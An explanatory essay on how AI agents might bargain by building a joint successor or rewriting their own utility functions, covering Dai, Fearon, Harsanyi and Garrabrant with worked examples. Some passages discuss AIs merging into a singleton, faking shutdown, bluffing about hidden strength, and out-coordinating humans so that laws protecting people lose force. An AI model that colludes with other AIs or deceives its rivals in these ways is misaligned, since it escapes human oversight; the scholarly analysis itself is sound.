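# Bargaining over future utility functions by self-modification and successor agents

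## Why would two agents build a common successor instead of trading or fighting?

Agents whose goals conflict can fight, divide the available resources, or sign a contract. If they can build other agents or rewrite themselves, they can also bargain over future utility functions, which means negotiating what some future agent will want. They may build a joint successor, give it goals that are a compromise between their own, and hand everything they have over to it. Or each may rewrite its own goals to the same compromise. In both cases, agents with different aims give way to one agent, or to several copies with one aim. Writers on the subject call this a merger.

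Most of the discussion concerns artificial intelligence (AI), since a program can be inspected and edited in ways that a person can't. The nearest human practice is probably dynastic marriage, in which two noble houses joined their claims in a common heir, though neither house could specify in advance what the heir would want.

### The terms of the problem

Suppose agent A wants only paperclips and agent B wants only staples. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A's utility could be the number of paperclips in existence. When outcomes are uncertain, an expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. With this utility function, A would choose 70 paperclips for certain over an even chance of 120 or none, because the gamble averages only 60.

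Suppose the two agents are competing for a territory with 100 units of raw material, split evenly between two regions. Each unit in region 1 yields 2 paperclips or 1 staple, and each unit in region 2 yields 1 paperclip or 2 staples. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no party can gain unless another loses. Turning everything into paperclips gives 150 paperclips and no staples, which is on the frontier even though B gets nothing. The outcome in which region 1 makes only paperclips and region 2 only staples, for 100 of each, is also on the frontier. An outcome with 75 of each is off the frontier, since both agents could have more.

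The disagreement point is what each party expects to get if they don't reach a bargain. Suppose A and B would then go to war, each with an even chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of everything. The winner would get four fifths of the territory's full yield of 150, or 120 of its favourite product, and the loser would get nothing, so each expects 60.

Self-modification is an agent's change to its own program, including its goals. A chess program that speeds up its own search routine makes a small self-modification. A would make a much larger one if it went from valuing only paperclips to valuing paperclips and staples equally. Without a deal, A has good reason not to do this, because a future A that cares about staples will make fewer paperclips, and the present A decides based on its present goals. A will therefore agree to the change only as part of an exchange in which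 B's matching change leads to more paperclips than A would otherwise get.

If the agents avoid war and split both regions evenly, each holds 25 units of each kind and makes 50 + 25 = 75 of its product. If A takes all of region 1 and B takes all of region 2, each makes 100. So of the 40 that each can gain over war, 15 comes from avoiding destruction and 25 from putting each region to its best use. To get those 25, the agents have to act on a joint plan as well as keep the peace.

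A joint successor would find the plan without being told anything about borders or shares. If its utility function counts a paperclip and a staple equally, it makes paperclips in region 1, where each unit yields either two paperclips or one staple, and staples in region 2. It ends up with 100 of each.

But trade would achieve the same result. Starting from the even split, A gives B its 25 units in region 2 in exchange for B's 25 units in region 1, and each side again makes 100. The successor can't produce more than the two agents can by trading, so any case for merging has to rest on the resources needed to maintain the arrangement.

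### Dai's comparison with two companies

The cryptographer Wei Dai began with this question in *trade or merge?*, a message sent on 16 July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai asked readers to consider two corporations that want to cooperate, either by trading or by merging. Trade involves the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing opportunities because one party knows something the other does not. A merger avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when people act on behalf of others whose interests they do not fully share. Employees shirk, managers spend time monitoring them, departments expand for their own sake, and bureaucracy increases. These problems get worse as a firm grows, which is one reason the economy has not merged into a single company.

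Two AIs face the same choice, and Dai thought that merging might be much more attractive for them. They would create a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. (A weight is the number that multiplies one party's utility in the compromise; the successor above used equal weights.) A merged company has continuing agency costs because its employees have private interests, but the third AI would avoid these because its only interests would be the ones its makers gave it. The original AIs would need to check only once, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed goals. Dai added that this seems much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running.

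Suppose the two regions yield 100 paperclips and 100 staples every year, and that after trading, A and B must each use 10 a year on patrols and inspections to make sure the other keeps to its side. Trade then leaves each with 90 a year. A merger that used up 40 from each side at the outset, and nothing later, would make up for that loss after four years. If a single swap settled matters irreversibly, there would be nothing to police, and the 40 would be wasted. The case for merging is therefore strongest where the parties must deal with each other for a long time and each has the means to cheat. It also depends on the successor staying true to its goals without supervision, since having to monitor it would bring back the agency costs.

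Trading can also miss opportunities. Suppose B discovers that part of region 2 is unusually good for making paperclips. As a trader, B has a motive to hide how little that land is worth to it and hold out for a high price, so some exchanges that would benefit both agents will fail. A successor that has inherited everything A and B knew doesn't have to bargain over the land.

Dai concluded from this comparison that, if the analysis is right, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything, which would then maximise a weighted average of all the original utility functions. The two-party argument applies repeatedly, because as long as two AIs remain, they lose something by staying separate and could share the gain from merging. Dai was right to say only "may", because the conclusion requires that AIs lose less by merging than by staying separate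 at every step, including the last ones, where the parties are very large and a mistake in checking the successor would be fatal to both.

Some minds may be unable to merge in this way. Dai observed that if they can modify themselves, they can instead agree that each will rewrite itself to maximise one combined utility function. This should work as well as merging, provided that someone, such as a third party they all trust, can verify and enforce the agreement. Dai called the result voluntary "borgification", after the Borg, a *Star Trek* collective that absorbs whomever it meets. The process may stop short of a singleton, because when only two such blocs remain, no third party is left to vouch for either. Building a new agent together avoids this problem, because each party can watch the work instead of having to trust that the other has rewritten itself as agreed.

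The message ends with two qualifications. The first is that the argument seems to assume that an intelligence is only an optimisation process, a view Dai had previously disputed. Dai answered that a mind might have some goals that do not fit this view, such as answering philosophical questions, but that once it has satisfied them, its work on the remaining goals can count as optimisation. The second, addressed to "nit-picking decision theorists", concerns agents that disagree about facts as well as values. Dai intended maximising the combined utility function to mean combining the agents' priors as well as their utility functions. An agent's priors are the probabilities it starts from before it sees new evidence.

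### How a merger might proceed

Dai's message contained almost no detail about the handover itself. A later outline came from an argument in the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. One participant had claimed that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war. On this view, an agent can send its source code as proof of good intentions, but it can also forge that code, and the more capable both agents are, the harder each will find it to believe the other. Destroying the other agent is then safer than trusting it.

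The reply was a procedure in four steps:

1. The two AIs bargain about the design of a joint AI, over any channel of communication they like.
2. They build it in a place that both of them monitor.
3. They transfer all their resources to it gradually.
4. Both originals shut down, and the new AI pursues their combined goals.

The procedure avoids the problem of forged source code because neither side has to reveal its code. Neither has to know what the other is really like, or even whether it is rational. Each needs to know only what the new machine is like, and it has watched that machine being built piece by piece. Gradual transfer also limits the risk to each side. If A handed over everything at once and B then refused, A would be at B's mercy, but if B refused after the first hundredth, A would lose little. The proposal also requires the parties to design the process so that any deviation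 helps the other side, which would leave neither with a motive to deviate.

An objector replied that it was already easy to imagine ways this procedure could fail. For example, both originals are supposed to shut down together, but one could pretend to do so and survive without a rival. Others objected elsewhere in the discussion that a side whose power is growing can prolong the negotiations until it is stronger, and that a weak side can exaggerate its strength, as a country might by parading wooden missiles. The proposer responded that an AI could devise a very secure merging process and that humans need not work out the details. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how the process would work. The four steps show that a merger can begin without mutual trust, but not that it can be completed without it.

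Scott Alexander's 2018 essay *The Hour I First Believed* popularized the idea as a "values handshake". It imagines a human-made AI that wants paperclips meeting an alien AI that wants thumbtacks, between their two galaxies. A war might destroy either of them. It would also use up material that could have become paperclips, and it might leave the winner too weak to resist another attacker. The loser might even ruin everything out of spite. If both can predict that the human-made AI would have a 60% chance of winning, they may instead agree on the design of a "child" AI that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix, and both rewrite themselves to become it. Compared with a treaty that draws a border, the handshake lets them use every resource where it is most useful without having to trade, and they would resist any third party together.

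Alexander's essay is not a technical proposal. Issawiki's entry on it, *The Hour I First Believed*, describes its subject as cooperation across many universes and notes that Alexander published the essay on April 1, which allowed for some plausible deniability. But the essay is more definite than Dai's message about how to weight each agent's values in the successor. It takes the weights directly from each agent's odds of winning the war they avoid.

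### Why rational parties still fight

All of this assumes that rational agents would rather settle than fight. Political scientists studied that assumption long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is a peaceful bargain that both states would prefer to war, because war is risky and uses up or destroys things that either side could have enjoyed. He was disputing the common view that rationally led states sometimes fight because no such bargain exists.

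Suppose two states dispute a stake worth 1 in total. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost it *c* and its opponent *d*. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c* to the first state and 1 − *p* − *d* to the second, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives the first a share between *p* − *c* and *p* + *d*. Such a division always exists because the costs are positive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's argument to states racing for superhuman AI, gives the example of a state with an 80% chance of victory, which should receive roughly 80% of the stake. If war would cost each side a tenth of the stake, both would be better off with any division from 70–30 to 90–10.

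The range is also wide for A and B. Each expects 60 from war, and the frontier runs from 60 paperclips and 120 staples to 120 paperclips and 60 staples. Any compromise between those endpoints gives both agents more than they expect from war, which raises the question of why anyone would fight.

Fearon found essentially two explanations for war that do not assume the states are irrational. One is private information: states know things about their own strength and resolve that their opponents do not, and they have an incentive to misrepresent them. Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of victory to 90%. War is now worth 0.9 × 120 = 108 paperclips to A, so A will refuse the 100–100 bargain. Both sides would do better than war if the successor made paperclips from 10 units of region 2, which would result in 110 paperclips and 80 staples, because war is now worth only 12 staples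 to B. But B does not know about the weapon, and A would claim to have one even if it didn't, to get the extra 10 paperclips. B therefore assumes A is bluffing and insists on 100 staples, and A attacks.

A often keeps the weapon secret because it would be less useful if the enemy knew about it. One of Fearon's cases is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army, perhaps partly because of that army's own policy of secrecy. The British, as recent allies of Japan, were better informed. Fearon also noted that research on lawsuits had followed the same course. Early work explained costly trials by the parties' differing expectations of the verdict, and later work traced those expectations to private information about the strength of each side's case.

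The other explanation is that the parties may be unable to commit themselves. A bargain that both prefer to war when they sign it can still fail, because one of them will later have reason to break it and both can foresee this. Suppose A and B agree to toss a coin for the entire territory. Before the toss, the agreement is worth 75 to each, compared with the 60 each expects from war. But the loser will fight, because war gives it an even chance of winning and honoring the agreement gives it nothing. Each party therefore expects only 60, the same as without the agreement.

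The same example also covers stakes that seem indivisible, such as a throne or a holy city. Powell (2006) argued that these should count as commitment problems rather than a separate cause of war. Rivals for a throne could avoid a battle by drawing lots, with odds that match their chances of winning it. But they can't commit to accepting the result, because the loser would still have an army and could fight anyway.

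The participants in the 2017 discussion disagreed over whether any of this applies to very capable AIs. The defender of mergers held that it does not, because sufficiently rational agents would agree on how a war would go, skip it, and divide the larger total in proportion. If they could not agree on a forecast, they could fight a simulated war, or a real one in 1% of the universe, and bind themselves to accept the result. In the two-region example, a war over 1% of the territory would destroy a fifth of that 1%, and each side would expect 74.85 instead of 60, but only if the loser keeps its word. The defender acknowledged that this standard of rationality already included the ability to commit. A critic who brought up Fearon replied that it was unclear whether superhuman intelligence brings that ability.

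Perhaps the best argument for building a successor is that it addresses the commitment problem. Once A and B have handed over their resources and shut down, no one is left to break the agreement. Until the transfer is complete, either agent could still break it.

Building a common successor less obviously solves the problem of private information. The defender suggested that if A claims a hidden advantage but fears losing it by revealing it, the two could agree on a way to check the claim. B could commit beforehand to giving A a larger share if the check succeeds, perhaps by building that promise into a successor while A watches. Critics found three weaknesses in this proposal. Claiming a secret advantage already reveals something. The advantage might itself be a way to cheat on such promises. And B would expose its own secrets by opening its successor to inspection, so both sides would have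 to submit everything to a neutral arbiter that controls all the relevant resources. Such an arbiter is more or less the merged AI, so if this last objection is right, the parties would need the merger before they could begin the negotiations meant to produce it.

Nobody in that exchange had a proof. The critic suspected that a lack of information bad enough to make agents fight instead of bargaining might also make them fight instead of agreeing to share information first. The critic proposed testing this with a simple game. Chance assigns one player a cost of war that the other cannot see. That player either opens negotiations or issues an ultimatum, and war follows if the other player rejects the ultimatum. The critic would then add a stage in which both players can agree to reveal what they know before they bargain, and work out whether war still occurs with positive probability.

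The critic also questioned whether each party is a single actor. Fearon deliberately assumed that states are, and set aside leaders who profit from a war while the population bears the losses. The critic saw no reason why a superintelligence must be a single agent either. If one part of it can collect the gains from fighting and leave the losses to another part, the waste of war is no longer enough reason for peace.

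### Whether shared goals are enough

Dai's argument assumes that once agents have merged and want the same thing, most of the difficulty of working together disappears. The economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier defended a very different way for agents that don't share goals to live together, has doubted this.

Hanson's 2009 blog post *Prefer Law To Values* compares the arrival of capable robots to immigration. Someone choosing a new country sensibly asks whether they can prosper there and whether the law keeps predators in check, rather than consulting surveys of what its inhabitants value. Hanson argued that people should likewise want robots that are productive and law-abiding, and need not care much what else the robots want, as long as they get it by mutually agreeable exchange. In his view, even when robots become vastly more capable than people, humans could live among them in comfortable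 retirement, provided the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans.

In Dai's terms, Hanson prefers trade under a common law. Dai argued in 2019 that the ability to merge would undermine this arrangement. AIs that could combine their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so a law that protects humans because the AIs also depend on it would lose its support. Hanson replied that it was "implausible on its face" that AI would be vastly better at coordination, but he remained open to argument. Dai recalled Hanson's earlier remark that many factors besides values influence coordination, and that even agents whose values match perfectly may coordinate poorly.

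Dai asked what those other factors were, since most of the difficulty of coordinating in the real world seemed to come from differences in values. Dai also offered an argument that does not depend on merging. AI designers, or evolution among AIs, will sooner or later explore a far larger range of possible minds than biological evolution could. Some of those minds are bound to coordinate much better than humans do, and designers will look for them because coordination is a competitive advantage. Dai granted that this outcome is not guaranteed, since the winning designs might give up some ability to coordinate in exchange for something else.

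Hanson's point is sound but limited, and the two-region example can illustrate it. Suppose A and B rewrite themselves to value paperclips and staples equally, but each stays where it was, with its own information and a poor connection to the other. Both may start working region 1 while region 2 lies idle. Although they share the same goals and neither has cheated, the result is worse than a competent trade. A single successor avoids this problem if it is truly unified, because in Dai's version it receives the original AIs' information along with their assets. Hanson's doubt therefore applies more strongly to agents that rewrite themselves and stay apart than to agents that hand everything to one machine. It also applies to that machine if its parts are so far apart that messages between them arrive late.

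## What should the successor's utility function look like?

Dai proposed that the successor should maximise a weighted average of its makers' utility functions, but did not argue for that formula over others. A and B could instead tell the successor to maximise the lower of the two counts, or the product of the number of paperclips and the number of staples. An argument for the weighted average had existed since the 1950s in welfare economics, where the parties are the members of a society and need a ranking of what is good for all of them together.

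### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions if two conditions hold. For A, B and their successor, a modern version of the conditions runs as follows:

1. A, B and the successor all rank gambles by expected utility, and all use the same probabilities.
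2. If A and B each find one gamble at least as good as another, so does the successor. If one of them also strictly prefers it, the successor strictly prefers it too.

The successor's utility function *V* then has the form

*V* = *aP* + *bS* + *c*,

where *P* is A's utility, *S* is B's utility, *a* and *b* are positive weights, and *c* is a constant that never affects a choice. (Parties that disagree about the probabilities need a different treatment.)

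The second condition is easier to defend for a merger than for a society. If the successor broke it, A and B would both prefer some other choice to one the successor makes, and they could have agreed on a better design. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about building an AI that acts for several people at once, defends the condition on similar grounds. It says it would be a little ridiculous for a group to rank two options equally, or in the reverse order, when every member prefers the same one. The post defends the first condition by saying that theorists widely regard the axioms behind expected utility as necessary for any rational agent, an assumption that later critics attacked.

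Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Their example is two people dividing fruit, but the steps carry over to A and B. Compare two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads means 100 paperclips and 100 staples, and tails means nothing at all. In the second, heads means 100 paperclips and tails means 100 staples. A has an even chance of 100 paperclips in both gambles, and B has an even chance of 100 staples in both. Neither cares which gamble the successor takes, so by the second condition the successor can't care either. If making nothing has utility 0 for the successor, the two expected utilities are equal only if

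*V*(100 paperclips and 100 staples) = *V*(100 paperclips) + *V*(100 staples).

The paperclips and the staples therefore contribute separately, and their contributions add up.

The other step is to show that each party's contribution is proportional to that party's own utility. A is indifferent between 100 paperclips for certain and a two-thirds chance of 150. B gets no staples either way, so B is indifferent as well, and the successor must be too. Its utility for 100 paperclips is then two thirds of its utility for 150. The same reasoning works for any number of paperclips or staples, so the successor's utility for paperclips is a fixed multiple of A's, and its utility for staples a fixed multiple of B's.

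The theorem rules out a successor that cares about equality between its makers. Such a successor would prefer the proof's first gamble, in which A and B succeed or fail together, to the second, in which exactly one of them gets anything. But A and B each look only at their own odds, so they are indifferent between the gambles, and Harsanyi's conditions require the successor to be indifferent too.

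Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, and economists have since published various replacements. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's proof has an unstated assumption, roughly that any outcome for one party can occur together with any outcome for the other. This assumption fails for A and B, who can't both have 150. Other proofs avoid the assumption, but they need linear algebra and don't guarantee that only one set of weights fits.

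The sign of the weights depends on how much the second condition demands. Harsanyi's 1955 version required only that the successor be indifferent whenever all the parties are. A successor that puts a negative weight on A and destroys every paperclip it finds could satisfy that. Marcus Pivato combines these variants into a single theorem in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a decision-maker violates the condition only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum, so a minor flaw in the successor's design would not take it far from Harsanyi's formula.

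### From the frontier to the weights

A second argument for the weighted sum starts from the outcomes. Each plan open to A and B is a point on a graph, with paperclips on the horizontal axis and staples on the vertical axis. The points fill an area whose outer edge, the Pareto frontier, is two straight segments that meet at a corner, where there are 100 of each. One segment runs from the corner to 150 staples and no paperclips, and the other runs from the corner to 150 paperclips and no staples.

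The area is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This is true of every bargaining problem when the axes measure expected utility, because the parties can reach any point on the line by tossing a fair or biased coin to choose between the plans at its ends.

Now lay a ruler against the outside of the area so that it touches the frontier at some chosen point. Because the area is convex, the ruler can lie so that the whole area is on one side of it. Along the ruler's edge, a weighted sum of the form

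*w* × paperclips + (1 − *w*) × staples

has the same value everywhere, and at every point on the inner side its value is lower. The chosen point therefore maximises that sum. Tilting the ruler changes *w*, and every point on the frontier has at least one tilt that fits, although at the two ends the weight on one party may be zero.

In region 1, the successor to A and B can make either 2 paperclips, worth 2*w* to it, or 1 staple, worth 1 − *w*, so it makes paperclips if *w* is above 1/3. In region 2, it can make either 1 paperclip, worth *w*, or 2 staples, worth 2(1 − *w*), so it makes paperclips only if *w* is above 2/3.

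| Weight on A | Region 1 | Region 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | staples | staples | 150 staples |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | paperclips | staples | 100 of each |
| above 2/3 | paperclips | paperclips | 150 paperclips |

An agent's weight in the mix is therefore not the share it receives. The 60–40 mix in Scott Alexander's story would give A and B exactly what a 50–50 mix gives them, and a 70–30 mix would leave B with nothing. This is because the corner of the frontier stays optimal across a wide range of weights, and beyond that range the optimum moves to one end of the frontier.

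### Why the weights need a scale

These numbers depend on A counting single paperclips and B counting single staples. Suppose A instead counts boxes of ten paperclips. Its preferences are the same, since more boxes means more paperclips, but a unit in region 1 is now worth 0.2 to A, and a unit in region 2 is worth 0.1. With equal weights, the successor makes 150 staples and no paperclips, because staples now score higher in both regions. To get back to 100 of each, the parties would have to set A's weight between 5/6 and 20/21.

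Nothing in A's preferences makes one unit more correct than the other. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, we construct a utility scale by picking two outcomes as endpoints and placing every other outcome according to the gambles the agent would accept. If you are indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry lies halfway between the other two. Different endpoints give different numbers for the same preferences. An agreement to "weight us equally" must therefore specify what counts as one unit for each party. Otherwise, a party that could choose its unit after signing could take everything.

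*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* makes the same point more bluntly, describing "maximise total utility", taken literally, as a type error, like adding dollars to degrees. It recommends using a resource that both parties value and can pay each other with. If each has enough to pay for any change of plan, they can measure gains in that resource and add them up. But such payments also make the frontier completely flat, because they transfer utility between the parties at a constant rate. The parties then know how to maximise the total, but the weighted sum no longer determines how to divide it.

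### Where a weighted sum leaves one side with nothing

Less than two months after proposing mergers, Dai found a case in which they fail. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes a paperclip AI and a staple AI that each get 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes their product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both get 0 if they ruin each other in a war or convert half each, so they have something to bargain about.

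Suppose a successor would have a 90% chance of reaching 60% if it devoted itself to paperclips, and an 89% chance if it devoted itself to staples. With equal weights, it would choose paperclips and ignore staples. If the staple AI knows these figures beforehand, it expects nothing from the merger and refuses. Changing the weights can only change which AI refuses.

Dai argues that each AI should agree to merge only if the merger gives it close to a 50% chance of success. This figure assumes that the two are evenly matched and that war would do little damage. In general, each should insist on at least the chance it would have without a merger. A successor that tossed a fair coin and then pursued the winning goal would give one AI a 45% chance and the other 44.5%. But an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers the toss, because the toss is worth the average of the two results, which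 can't exceed the better one. Dai concluded that two agents that standard decision theory counts as rational may refuse to merge into a rational agent and yet agree to merge into an "irrational" one. Standard decision theory was made for individuals, and an AI may have to represent a group.

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave a simpler example in 2025. Alice and Bob each have a utility function that is linear in cake, so a second slice is worth exactly as much as the first. If they build a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it either weights Alice more and gives her all the cake, weights Bob more and gives him all of it, or weights them equally and is indifferent to who gets what. Neither would accept a successor that favours the other. The indifferent successor is fragile, because the smallest outside incentive would lead it to take every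 slice from one and give it to the other. Ngo argued that this happens because once Alice and Bob have merged, nothing in the successor respects their interests separately. They might want it to value fairness between them, which a weighted sum can't represent.

Both examples depend on a straight frontier. If a second slice were worth less than the first, the frontier would curve, and each choice of weights would give a single division. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the cake they get. A successor with equal weights then halves the cake, and one with weights of 60–40 gives Alice about 69% of it. Defenders of the weighted sum expect most real agents to have diminishing returns like these, since few have goals as simple as a count of one thing. That may be right for people dividing a cake, but it is less clear for Dai's AIs, whose goals are all-or-nothing, or for agents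 such as A and B, who want as much as possible of one product and value each extra unit as much as the last.

### Coin tosses, random weights and differences in cost

The simplest reply to Dai is that the AIs can toss the coin before building anything. Both AIs hand over their power, a coin they both trust picks a winner, and the successor they then build maximises the winner's utility function alone. That successor is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. If one AI is stronger, the coin can be biased in its favour. The loser will wish it could back out, but that is true of many bargains.

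But this would be a bad deal for A and B, because a toss for the whole territory is worth only 75 to each, while the compromise successor gives each 100.

A better version uses chance only where the frontier is flat. The parties bargain over a lottery between different sets of weights, draw one set, and build the successor with it. Consider the bargain that accounts for A's secret weapon, 110 paperclips and 80 staples. It lies partway along a straight segment, so the successor can choose it only if the weight on A is exactly 2/3. At that weight, the successor gives a score of 100 to the bargain, to 100 of each, and to 150 paperclips with no staples, so it has no reason to prefer the bargain. Instead, the parties can draw a weight on A of 1/2 with probability 80% and 0.9 with probability 20%. The successor then makes 100 of each in the first case and 150 paperclips in the second, which averages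 110 paperclips and 80 staples. As expected utility maximisers with linear utilities, A and B value this lottery as much as the certain division.

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a doctoral student in computer science, asked why the parties would need a lottery when they could merge into the agent represented by the line along the flat stretch. That agent has a weight of exactly 2/3 here and is indifferent between all the points on the line, so the parties could add a rule for breaking ties in favour of 110 and 80. This works as long as the yields are exactly what the parties thought. If a unit in region 2 turned out to yield 1.01 paperclips instead of 1, there would no longer be a tie, and the successor would make only paperclips. The lottery seems preferable because it is more robust. Neither 1/2 nor 0.9 is near a threshold, so the same small error would change almost nothing.

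Sudhir also thought that Ngo's objection to weighted sums, that the parties could lie about their utilities, conflated two issues. A weighted sum describes the outcome an efficient group reaches, and designing a procedure to reach it is a separate problem. Under ideal conditions, with perfect competition, no transaction costs and no private information, a market reaches such an outcome without anyone having to report a utility function.

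A third reply is that Alice and Bob don't need a coin, because uncertainty about the world will usually serve the same purpose. Cake is rarely equally easy to provide for both of them. Suppose their budget will buy either 12 slices for one of them or 10 for the other, and they don't yet know who will be cheaper to supply, but each is equally likely to be. If they always split the budget evenly, each gets 6 slices half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 5.5. A successor that gives their utilities equal weight will spend the whole budget on whoever is cheaper to supply, so each has a 50% chance of getting 12 slices, an average of 6. Both can therefore expect more cake under this rule, even though it will leave one of them with none.

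The same is possible in Dai's example, because the staple AI refuses only if it knows the chances of success before the merger. If neither AI knew which goal would be easier, and both thought the two possibilities equally likely, both could accept the ordinary weighted sum. Ngo accepted the arithmetic but replied that the approach fails when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. The parties must agree beforehand on how likely each case is, and if one of them secretly knows that its own cake will be cheap, equal weights unfairly disadvantage the other.

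### The independence axiom

Dai's "irrational" successor prefers a coin toss to either of its results, which conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. If the parties instead toss the coin before building the successor, no single agent needs to have this preference.

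Independence conflicts with a strict preference for a coin toss between the two goals. Suppose the successor finds a paperclip victory at least as good as a staple victory, and suppose each prospect then has a one-half chance of being replaced by a paperclip victory. The first is still a certain paperclip victory, and the second is now a coin toss between the two goals. By independence, the certain victory must still be at least as good, so the successor can't strictly prefer the toss. If it finds the staple victory better, the same argument works with the goals reversed.

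Harsanyi's proof fails without the independence axiom, an objection that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace to the economist Peter Diamond in 1967. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post, compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive from the other postulates before finding that consistent geometries exist without it. Of the four standard axioms, independence is the one that forces an agent's preferences to be linear in probabilities, and most rival theories of choice under risk weaken it.

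The mathematician Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom because it prevents a group from being fair to its members. His example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and since Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. Then Bob hears of a job that would make California far better for him than either city, while Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They think he has an 80% chance of an offer. They decide to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because the chance of California already favors Bob. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference between Atlanta and Boston, which independence forbids.

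The usual objection is that someone could exploit such a couple. Once the offer falls through and California is ruled out, Boston again looks better than Atlanta, so they pay a small sum to change their plan, perhaps after paying another to adopt it. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and, at each stage, considers only what is still possible. Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse to switch, because they still take into account that Bob might have had California and keep to what they agreed. *On The Independence Axiom* defends this as "resolute choice", a theory the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in 1990. An agent that sticks to its plan can't be exploited by an offer to abandon it, even if the plan now looks poor. A successor that can rewrite itself would also have to keep wanting to be resolute. Gustafsson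 (2022) disagrees with this defence, using arguments about exploitation to support every axiom of expected utility and devoting a chapter to the case against resolute choice.

### Garrabrant's geometric alternative

Garrabrant proposes a weighted product instead of a weighted sum. The successor calculates each party's expected utility, raises it to the power of that party's weight, and multiplies the results. With equal weights, this picks the same option as multiplying the two expected utilities, which is John Nash's formula for a fair bargain.

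The couple's choice comes out as Garrabrant describes if, for example, their utilities are as follows:

| | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Boston | 3 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| California if offered, otherwise Atlanta | 3.4 | 8.4 | 11.8 | 28.56 |
| California if offered, otherwise Boston | 3 | 9 | 12 | 27 |

California is worth 3 to Alice and 10 to Bob. The sum of their utilities favours Boston whether or not California is possible. The product favours Boston when the choice is only between Boston and Atlanta, but it favours Atlanta as the fallback when Bob has an 80% chance of California.

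The product also solves the cake problem. If the successor gives the whole cake to Alice with probability *q* and to Bob otherwise, their expected shares are *q* and 1 − *q*. The product *q*(1 − *q*) is zero if either is certain to get everything and is highest, at 0.25, for a fair toss. With weights of 60–40, the best *q* is 60%. In Dai's example, equal weights lead to a fair toss whether the two goals are equally easy or one is slightly easier. A weight of about 0.73 on A leads to 110 paperclips and 80 staples. If region 2 then yields 1.01 paperclips per unit, the result shifts only to about 110 and 79, whereas the weighted sum would have jumped to an extreme.

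Units also stop mattering. If A counts boxes of ten, every product becomes a tenth of what it was, and the best plan is still the best. *unpacking geometric rationality*, a step-by-step reconstruction of Garrabrant's theory, illustrates this with one person paid in dollars and another in yen. Multiplying the two gives a strange unit, but a larger product is still better. The zero point of each scale does matter, because two losses multiplied together make a positive number, so a careless successor might choose a plan that harms both its makers. The reconstruction measures each party's gain from what it would get without cooperating and throws out any plan that makes someone worse off. It treats the choice of zero point as an unsolved problem, especially for groups of more than two, where some members may cooperate without the rest. It also describes a drawback of the couple's behaviour, which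 it otherwise presents as wise: discovering a new option can reverse the ranking of old ones, so the successor may have to reconsider everything whenever it learns of one.

### Can a weighted sum do the same?

Defenders of the weighted sum reply that if a merger falls short of the Pareto frontier, some other merger would give both parties more, and neither has a reason to sign the worse one. They will therefore agree on a point on the frontier, and every such point maximises some weighted sum. Where the frontier is flat, many points maximise the same weighted sum, so the parties can use a lottery over weights to reach the one they agreed on. Bargaining determines where on the frontier they end up, but the successor is an expected utility maximiser in any case.

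The argument works surprisingly well against Garrabrant's own example. If Alice gets a weight of 0.7 and Bob 0.3, California scores 5.1, Atlanta 4.1 and Boston 3.6, so an ordinary weighted-sum successor goes to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't. That is the plan the couple thought fair, and the successor will never have a reason to change it. The fairness comes entirely from the weights, which the couple choose after considering Bob's chances of a job.

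The frontier argument also limits how a geometric successor can use its product. If it waits to learn whose cake is cheaper before maximizing the product of Alice's and Bob's slices, it will split the budget evenly each time, and they will average 5.5 slices each when both could have had 6. To reach the frontier, it has to choose a complete plan before it learns anything, maximizing the product of their expected slices over all cases. But then maximizing some weighted sum would have led to the same plan.

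The part of Garrabrant's case that still stands concerns possibilities that the parties fail to foresee. Weights of 70–30 are right for a couple with an 80% chance of California. If there had never been such a chance, the couple would choose Atlanta under the same weights, but Boston if they maximized the product. Parties that can list every possibility beforehand can choose weights to suit the whole list, but those that can't might reasonably prefer a rule that adjusts the balance as new options appear, even if it makes their choices somewhat less consistent.

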